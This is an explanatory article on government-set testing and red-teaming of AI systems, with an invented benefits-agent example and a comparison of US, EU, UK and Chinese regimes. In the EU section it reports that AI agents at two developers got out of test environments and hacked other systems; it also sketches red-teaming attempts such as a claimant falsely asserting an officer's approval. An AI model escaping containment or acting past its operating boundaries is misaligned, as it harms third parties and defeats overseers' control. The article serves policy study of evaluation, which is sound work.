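# Independent evaluation and red-teaming of AI systems under government-set criteria

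## The roles in a government-set test

In a government-set test of an AI system, a public authority sets the questions, the pass marks and the conditions for stopping, and someone other than the developer carries out the test. The *developer* is the company that builds the system, sells it or both. An *independent evaluator* is a body that tests the system, did not build it and gains nothing if it passes. In part of the test, the evaluator gives the system questions or tasks and counts the right answers. The rest is *red-teaming*, in which the evaluator makes authorised attempts to get the system to do what it must not do.

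Governments had products tested this way long before AI. American rules, for example, call for independent testing of children's products. The general practice is called *conformity assessment*, which Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, define as demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, reduces it to a few questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? The last question matters more for an AI system than for a product like a toaster, because the developer can replace the model overnight.

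### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a public benefits office wants to buy an AI agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer. The agent reads claims, looks up records, works out what the office owes each claimant and prepares the payment. It must not make a payment without an officer's approval, or disclose another claimant's record to the person it is dealing with. Each of these rules is an *operating boundary*, a stated limit on what a system may do, for whom and under what conditions. A *breach* is an observed case of the agent acting outside an operating boundary.

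The government will let the office use the agent only if it meets two *thresholds*. It must answer at least 90% of a set of sealed questions correctly, "sealed" meaning that neither the developer nor the public has seen them. And when the evaluator tries to make it cross a boundary, it may do so in at most 1% of attempts. On 200 questions that comes to 180 right answers, and over 1,000 attempts to no more than ten breaches. (The figures are as invented as the office.)

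A sealed question might give the agent a claimant's wages, rent and household and ask for the weekly entitlement. A red-teaming attempt might be a message from a claimant who insists that an officer already approved the payment by phone.

### Five roles

A government-set test requires five jobs. Under *self-testing*, the developer itself designs, runs and reports the test, so one company does the first four jobs.

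| Role | In the benefits-office case | Under self-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | A ministry | The developer |
| Holding the questions | The ministry, which gives them to the evaluator for the test | The developer |
| Running the test | An independent evaluator | The developer |
| Supplying the system | The developer | The developer |
| Deciding on the result | The benefits office, within the ministry's thresholds | The developer for release, the customer for purchase |

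Whoever sets the criteria decides much of the outcome before the test is run. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but ignores the heating element. Meeting that standard does not establish that the pot is safe. A ministry that wrote 200 questions on calculating entitlements and none on privacy would make the same mistake, even if everyone then ran the test honestly.

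Designing a test and running it are often separate jobs. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, money and model access the test depends on. In a 2025 joint exercise among national AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They call the reverse arrangement, running tests that others designed, "execution without design". An evaluator working to government-set criteria is largely in that position, so it can vouch for how the test went but much less for whether the test covered the right questions.

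The roles are never quite separate, though. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a score correctly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built, and that some methods of drawing out a model's abilities need to be adapted for each model. Red-teaming has the same problem, because attackers who can only follow a script are not very effective. The ministry can define what counts as a breach and set the number of attempts, but it has to let the evaluator devise many of them.

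The supplier of the system controls the version under test, the logs and the technical records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it completely, credibly and on time, and the audits suffered. The paper proposes that an evaluator should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right, so that nobody can pass by withholding evidence. That seems right, provided the deciding authority does not treat the finding as a pass.

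The *deciding authority* is the body that uses a test result to decide, for example, whether to release, buy or restrict a system. The test report does not contain that decision. Conformity assessment routinely separates evaluation from decision. European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021) explains that clause 7.6.2 of ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, requires people who took no part in the evaluation to make the certification decision. Kalkar and colleagues apply this principle to AI. They want evaluators' findings to count as "evidence, not verdicts", with regulators, courts, insurers and buyers deciding how to act on them.

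### Splitting the roles or gathering them

When one developer holds the first four roles, the result can be skewed without anyone cheating. The company can drop an awkward question, rerun a test after a poor result, or set the pass mark after seeing the score, and each choice may look reasonable to the people making it. Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret the results.

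A government can divide these roles in more than one way. The fullest separation gives each role to a different body. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers and standards bodies only write the rules, and that licensed evaluators apply them under someone else's oversight. American workplace safety already works roughly this way. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets the policies, and private laboratories, which it recognises and audits, assess the products.

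At the other end, one agency writes the questions, keeps them, runs the test and rules on the result. Thurnherr and colleagues see tighter security, access to classified information and independence from AI companies as advantages of having a government institute develop the test itself. The drawbacks are that it is expensive and leaves fewer outside evaluators. Regulators can order an evaluation, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that they rarely know enough about the subject matter to design the criteria. Two other arrangements fall between the extremes. Joint development with contractors brings in specialists but takes some coordination. Grants to outside groups encourage experiment and replication but leave the government with less control over quality.

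Whether one agency should both write and mark a test ought to depend on the subject. If a test checks whether a model helps with biological weapons, the questions may themselves be dangerous, so there is a strong case for giving both roles to a single agency with security clearances. A test about housing benefit involves little classified material, and the bigger danger is that an agency will write poor questions and mark the answers itself, with nobody in a position to notice. Separating the roles does not guarantee a sound test either. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

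### First, second and third parties

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* gives older testing terms for these roles. The first party is the supplier or manufacturer, the second party is the purchaser or user, and the third party is independent of both and has no interest in their transactions. NIST treats government as a fourth case because of its special role in regulation.

By these definitions, the benefits office would be a second party if it tested the agent itself. Although the office is a public body and looks neutral, it wants the agent to work, and it may have a backlog of claims and a budget that already assumes the savings. Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, defines third-party work as independent of "user interests" as well as of the supplier.

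Writers on AI often define these parties differently. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), first-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation is done under contract, and only independent evaluation counts as third-party. A testing firm hired by the developer could therefore be a third party in NIST's sense but a second party in *FLARE-AI*'s. To interpret a claim that an AI product has passed "third-party testing", a reader needs to know who hired the tester. Merkel's slides, which follow the NIST tradition, note that even a third party has a financial interest in the assessment, though it has no stake in the sale.

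### What exactly is under test

A *model* is the trained network that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. A *system* is the model plus its instructions, tools and filters, the databases it can reach and the people who supervise it. A test of one may reveal little about the other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call judging a whole from an isolated component an abstraction error. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and governance.

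The benefits office example shows the difference. Suppose the model on its own would issue a payment to anyone who asked. The system may still keep within its first boundary if the office's payment software refuses every instruction without an officer's electronic signature. Conversely, a cautious model may behave well in the laboratory but disclose a neighbour's record in use, if it is connected to a search tool that returns the records of everyone at the same address. Both thresholds in the example therefore apply to the system as the office will run it.

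A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, lists new tools, further training and longer inputs among the changes after release that may require another test. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying each finding to a recorded version, purpose and set of users, and to a statement of which decisions the system makes and which ones people make.

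The two thresholds also involve different kinds of test. A *capability test* measures what the system can do. Evaluators usually want its best performance, so they adjust prompts, tools and settings to get it, which is called *elicitation*. A *safeguard test* measures how well protective measures hold up when someone tries to defeat them. A *safeguard* may be training that teaches the model to refuse, a filter on its answers, or the signature check in the payment software. The two kinds of test can overlap, since an evaluator sometimes has to break a safeguard to find out what the system can do.

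The meaning of a high capability score depends on the purpose of the test. It is a warning in the AI Security Institute's tests for chemical and biological misuse, but it is what the customer is paying for in the benefits office. The benefits office needs to test both what the agent can do and whether it stays within its boundaries, because an agent can do well on one test and badly on the other. An agent might calculate 97% of entitlements correctly and still give a claimant's file to anyone who claims to be her daughter, while a useless agent that refused every request would never breach a boundary.

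Boundaries also need to be precise enough that two people watching the same event would agree on whether a breach occurred. For example, "No payment without an officer's approval" leaves unclear whether one click can approve a batch of 300 payments, and whether the approval still holds if the agent changes an amount after the officer has looked at it. The ministry has to settle such points before the test, because afterwards each side will know which answer suits it.

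### Why developers test themselves, and why outsiders test too

According to Merkel, the supplier's own declaration that it has met the requirements is by far the most common form of conformity assessment for products worldwide. AI rules follow the same pattern. Of the 136 provisions examined in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), ninety provided for self-assessment and thirty allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either.

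There are good reasons for this. The developer knows how it built the system, holds the records and can test at any time without negotiating for access. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises on information policy, also judged internal evaluation more mature and robust than independent evaluation at that time. The developer is also quicker. Even the AI Security Institute's lightest level of testing, which is automated, takes one to two weeks from start to finished report, and its most thorough level can take several weeks for the testing alone. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months. An outsider who starts when the model is finished can use up much of that gap, whereas the developer can test throughout training and fix a fault the same day.

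NTIA reports a worry that companies forced to publish their internal findings will look less hard for faults. This worry is plausible and supports letting companies keep those findings private, but it does not show that outsiders should not run their own tests.

The main objection to relying on self-testing is that developers have a conflict of interest, because they profit from a pass. NTIA observes that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Thurnherr and colleagues find this conflict in developing, conducting and interpreting tests, and think it most serious where the results inform regulation. They add that outside evaluators who depend on repeat business from developers face a milder form of the same pressure. The conflict of interest does not prove that developers' scores are higher than outsiders', which is an empirical question.

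Outsiders also know things the developer does not. State evaluators can draw on national-security information. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites the lack of in-house skills at many companies as one reason outside firms are valuable. For the benefits agent, the most useful red-teamer might be someone a software company is unlikely to employ, such as a retired claims officer who has heard many fraudsters' stories in person.

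Self-testing is sometimes enough on its own. Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where failure would do little harm, where penalties deter bad products, or where somebody can pull such products from the market. The benefits agent only partly fits this description. The office can switch the agent off and may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but it can't undo the harm of giving someone's address to a violent former partner. The case for an outside test is therefore strongest at the disclosure boundary, even if the developer's own tests are excellent.

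The UK roadmap reports that assurance firms struggle to get information from the companies they examine, which may cite commercial confidentiality or security concerns. The AI Security Institute also considered the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A pass in the benefits-office test would therefore show only that this version of the agent, in this configuration, met two thresholds against the questions and attacks that the evaluator used.

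## What governments control in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China

No government yet tests advanced AI exactly the way the invented ministry tests its benefits agent. The United States has a secret benchmark and a secret threshold, but a model that crosses the threshold can still go on sale. The European Commission can order a model off the market but has no question set or pass mark of its own. Britain writes and runs its own tests but has no power to act on the results. China's system is the closest to the ministry's, because it publishes pass marks, its officials test the product themselves, and a company that fails cannot launch. But the Chinese test mostly covers what a chatbot says, especially about politics, and puts much less emphasis on what it can do.

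### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA, the country's electronic spying agency) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA, which defends civilian networks). The scheme had to include a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a voluntary framework for developers to submit their models.

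Under the order, a test would go roughly like this. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials run the benchmark and compare the result with the threshold. If the result is above the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which the government helps to choose. After that, the developer can release the model.

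The order attaches no penalty to the designation and requires no repairs. It also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The American threshold therefore only identifies models the government would like to see early, and on paper the developer still decides whether to release them.

The 30 days are a maximum and end at the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Since the most thorough tests at Britain's AI Security Institute can take several weeks, a month is workable but leaves little time to fix what the testers find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the scheme, including a review that is too short, developers who decline to take part and criteria that cover too few models. The benchmark measures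 only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent help with a pathogen could score below the threshold.

The order is unclear about who sets the threshold and who applies it. It directs the three officials to determine the threshold, then adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, this means the NSA director sets the threshold, but it leaves open who decides whether each model crosses it. Commentators have mostly read the provision more broadly. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says the director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that this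 decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

If the broader reading is right, one official both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Developers don't fund these centres, and the centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the centres have no stake in whether a model gets the label. This addresses the concern about developers' money but not the one about the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The department would be choosing and paying the people who check its own agency's benchmark.

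A further problem is that the NSA is likely to be a customer of the developers. Three days after signing the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so it has obvious uses for a model that is good at this. Although the agency is independent of the developers, being a likely customer makes it closer to what NIST calls a second party than to a third party.

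As things stand, then, the American government is itself the tester, and the order gives no evaluator outside government a defined role.

It is also unclear how much testing the government can do. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not specify the resources for building the benchmark. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA's budget. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the NSA director must consult, is leaving his post, and the Pentagon's chief information officer is reportedly set to fill in (Otto, 2026, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*).

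All this probably shifts the work further towards the NSA. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme. Its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation, also without details.

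Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on meetings with industry the next day. By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one that the developer does not release for others to download and run) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This wording is broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capability, but without definitions it is hard to tell what else it covers.

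During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Various administration officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. That is sensible, since a result applies only to the version tested, but the government then sees a model when the developer has the least time and willingness to change it.

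The framework excludes open models. These could be reviewed before their developers publish them, which is the last point at which a review could prevent harm. There is a practical reason for the exclusion, since a 30-day preview is of little use once thousands of people have downloaded a model. Axios also reports that many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside the scheme.

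Developers helped to write the rules. The order told officials to design the framework with developers, and Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that companies received a draft and sent back edits. At the August meeting, companies could read the final document but not scan or photograph it, so they are working partly from memory. The document contained no process for telling the public about incidents. The administration declined to hand over key papers even after a freedom-of-information suit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

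Some critics don't accept that the scheme is voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one who calls it a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses a similar phrase in his title. The text of the order contradicts them. But the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, and competitors that saw this may not feel free to decline to take part.

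### CAISI, the civilian tester

Before the order, American testing of AI models ran mainly through a small civilian office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it from the Biden-era AI Safety Institute in 2025 and kept it inside NIST. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its duties. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and looks for backdoors in them. In addition, it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This duty is in tension with testing, because an office that defends an industry abroad has some interest in that industry's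 products looking good.

CAISI cannot stop a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Congress has never written CAISI's responsibilities into law. A Commerce Secretary set them out in a press release, and another could presumably change them the same way.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release, though the Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for publishing the tests and did not include every leading company. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government signed more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CNN later reported that the agency deleted an announcement, apparently the one about these agreements, within days.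 The White House had asked for the deletion on the grounds that the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order.

The order gave CAISI a marginal role in the new scheme. The three lead officials consult several people, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. CAISI's mandate is also for unclassified evaluations, so it doesn't cover the classified benchmark.

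A week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the administration was curbing CAISI's public work (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, 2026). According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd then wrote to the White House, asking it to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He mentions CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, work that businesses could use when deciding what to avoid.

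The pause seems to have lasted. In November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the office had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the office more prominence and money.

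CAISSI still publishes advice on how to test AI systems. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on CAISSI's draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. But a buyer who wants to know how a particular model performed gets much less from CAISSI than a year ago.

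It isn't unusual for a government to do the testing itself. An ABC News story compares AI with cars, which federal testers crash into walls with dummies inside before analysing the damage and publishing the data. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI's reports on AI models had stopped.

### The American bills

Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would give a civilian body more power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stricter state laws in place.

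The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan's main concern is which part of government oversees AI. In a statement Nolan quotes, she says AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The June order expressly avoids giving the government that authority.

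The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, during which the leading developers might release several generations of models.

A regulator with the power to block models would need a threshold for refusing release. The cyber benchmark in the June order would not automatically provide one, because its threshold is for identifying which models the government should examine. A very capable model with good safeguards could be well over that threshold and still be fit for release.

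### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the power that American agencies lack. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Because this threshold is based on computation rather than test scores, a developer can work out whether a model will exceed it before testing the model.

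Developers of these models do the routine testing. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (much the same as red-teaming), and to assess and reduce the risks they find.

The European Commission can first demand documents from a developer. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can then evaluate the model if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Such an investigation might follow a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that the Act created. The Commission can request access through the programming interface that customers use or by deeper technical means, including access to source code. It may also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

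EU law provides for an independent evaluator whom the developer neither chooses nor pays. The Commission decides in each case whether to appoint one.

After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access for an evaluation is grounds for a fine. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did.

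The Act sets no test questions or pass mark, and the Commission has not built a testing staff on the British scale. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million in contracts for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors are therefore likely to write many of any questions it uses.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to bring in qualified independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, on top of its own tests. It is exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty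 when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator and states in its own safety framework how much risk it will accept. The Commission sees the results in a report on the model and can challenge them. The independent evaluation therefore uses criteria that are largely the developer's. A developer that has not signed the code (Meta refused in 2025) must still meet the Act's requirements but can propose another way to do so.

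The Commission may soon make its first serious use of the new powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

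According to the same article, some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover this kind of testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". The developers can truthfully say that they never meant to test in the real world, but the Commission can respond that the hacked systems were real. If the exemption applies, the Commission will be able to evaluate a model once it is on the market but may have little say over it in the months before, when its developer is testing the most capable versions.

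### Britain

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it is not a regulator. The institute has aimed from the start to test the most advanced models before release, but developers decide whether to release them.

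The institute designs its own tests, decides what counts as a worrying result, runs the tests and writes the report. In practice, it holds more of the five roles than any single American agency, but it has no decision-making authority. It studies dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks, and how well safeguards withstand attack. It keeps its sensitive test questions private but shares many of its tools, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which it released in 2024 for anyone to use.

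Britain has no threshold that determines whether a model passes or fails. The institute tells the developer what it found, ideally in time to fix problems, informs the government, and publishes some of its results. As in the United States, the government does the testing itself. The institute sometimes hires outside specialists, but no independent evaluator has a defined role in the decision.

The institute relies on developers to grant it access voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had yet to let it test models before release, despite the promises made at the British government's AI summit the previous November. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. Voluntary testing can therefore work, but the institute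 had waited months for access and could not make developers provide it sooner.

A developer still has reasons to cooperate. It gets free testing from skilled people who have seen its competitors' models, and some of these testers have access to classified information. A developer is likely to find this most attractive when the tests come early and the findings stay private. It may find testing much less attractive if a bad result could block a release, which is an argument for keeping the institute out of regulation. The argument against doing so is that a developer can now ignore a bad result without facing any legal consequence from the institute.

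The secrecy in Washington could also affect the British institute, because most of the models it wants to see are American. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Axios reports that it is also unclear whether a foreign government could count as a "trusted partner". If the American government restricted sharing, the institute would have no legal right of access.

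### China

In China, a company has to file a public chatbot with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other departments set this rule in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023). It applies to services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. A company that uses a model only internally does not need to file.

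The numbers are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It largely carries over figures from a technical document that regulators had used since early 2024. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to treat it as compulsory.

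The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, and others cover discrimination, business misconduct, and violations of privacy and other personal rights. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, then put at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, to the model and check the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

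A separate test covers refusals. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second, so it can't pass by refusing everything. It also can't pass by avoiding all questions about China, because many of the questions it should answer are about the country's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups.

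The developer also has people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from its training data, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable.

So far this is self-testing to a government specification. The state sets the subjects, the number of questions and the pass marks, and the developer writes the questions and marks the answers. The developer can hire a firm to do the assessment but does not have to, and the firm would be working for the developer.

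The developer then sends the provincial branch of the regulator its self-assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and other documents, and gives the branch access to the service. Provincial officials review the filing and test the model with their own questions, which are not public, before passing the case to the national office, which makes the final decision.

In the *Financial Times* article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, 2024), an employee at an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special team from the regulator came to its office and did the testing in a conference room. The company failed the first time and was not told clearly why. It asked its peers for advice, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

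Companies prepare for the test by filtering their training data, keeping long lists of sensitive words up to date and adding software that replaces risky answers as they appear. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that specialised agencies had sprung up to help companies pass, which people in the industry compared to coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Because the subjects and pass marks are published, these agencies already know most of what the test covers, and a company that has talked to enough others that took it can also guess a fair part of the official questions. A pass is good evidence that a chatbot can give acceptable answers when officials ask, but weaker evidence of how it will answer users who phrase questions in ways the company didn't prepare for.

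A company that fails the test can't lawfully offer the service to the public, and the regulator can act against services that launch without filing. The regulator publishes a list of services that have passed, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. The list names each service and its company but doesn't include scores. The state both does the testing and makes the decision, and no independent evaluator has a defined role.

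The table compares the four regimes. The American column covers the voluntary scheme under the June order. CAISI's separate agreements are also voluntary.

| | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Cyber capability; reportedly "national security risks" more broadly | Compliance with the AI Act and systemic risk | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Content of answers, refusals and training data |
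| Who writes the questions | Federal agencies, in secret | The developer and its evaluators; the Commission or its experts if it investigates | The AI Security Institute | The developer, to a state specification; officials for their own test |
| Who sets the threshold | The NSA director, in secret | The law sets a computing threshold for the category; the developer sets its own risk limits | Nobody sets a pass mark | The state, in a published standard |
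| Who runs the test | Government agencies | The developer and external evaluators; the Commission or its experts if it investigates | The AI Security Institute | The developer, then officials |
| Who sees the result | Government agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The developer and the Commission | The developer and the government; the public sees some reports | The developer and officials; the public sees a list of passes |
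| Who can act on it | The developer; the order creates no power to block | The Commission, by fines, restriction or recall | The developer | The regulator, by refusing the filing |
| Role of an evaluator outside government | None defined | Optional for the Commission; promised, with exceptions, by developers that sign the code | None defined | None defined; the developer may hire one |

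## Writing the questions and keeping them secret

The methods for writing test questions are similar for most subjects. The benefits office is a convenient example because its questions are safe to describe.

### From a claim to a question

The ministry starts with the claim it wants the test to support. One such claim is that this version of the agent, given the records an officer would have, works out the correct weekly payment for the kinds of case this office receives. This wording specifies the system, the task and the cases to which a score will apply, whereas "the agent understands benefits law" is too vague. The two operating boundaries, on approval and disclosure, need separate claims.

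Next, the ministry has to define a correct answer. It must decide whether to accept an amount that is two cents out, or a correct amount reached by applying the wrong rule. If a payslip is missing, a good officer would ask for it, but an agent that did the same would be marked wrong under a scheme that accepts only figures. The ministry must define unsafe behaviour just as carefully. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), for a programme on the risks of AI applications, uses "test packets" that describe unsafe behaviour for a particular application and task. A packet for the benefits agent might specify that confirming a neighbour's address counts as disclosure even if the caller already knew it.

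The tasks should come from real use. Suppose that 60% of last year's claims were simple renewals, 25% were changes of circumstance and 15% were hard cases, such as children who spend half the week with each parent. A proportional sample of 200 would have 120, 50 and 30 of these. An agent could then reach the 180 right answers it needs while getting 20 of the 30 hard cases wrong. If the ministry cares about hard cases, it should include more of them and report the score on them separately.

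Old case files are a good source of questions, but some of the original decisions will be wrong, so officers have to work out the answers again. The files also describe real people, so the ministry must change names, dates and amounts. The developer may have received some of the files when it built the agent, and questions copied from those would partly test the agent's memory, so the ministry should use files that the developer never had.

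A finished question might describe a single parent with two children who earns $520 a fortnight after tax and pays $150 a week in rent. The (invented) rules allow the household $210 a week, deduct 55 cents for every dollar of weekly earnings above $100, and add 80% of the rent. Weekly earnings are $260, so the deduction is 55% of $160, or $88. That leaves $122, and adding $120 for rent makes $242. An agent that misses the word "fortnight" will treat the earnings as $520 a week, reduce the allowance to zero and answer $120. The marking rule accepts only $242, but it lists $120 as a known mistake so that the ministry can see why answers go wrong.

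Two experienced officers should answer every question independently. If they disagree because they read a regulation differently, the fault is in the regulation, and the ministry should leave the question out until it has decided which reading is right.

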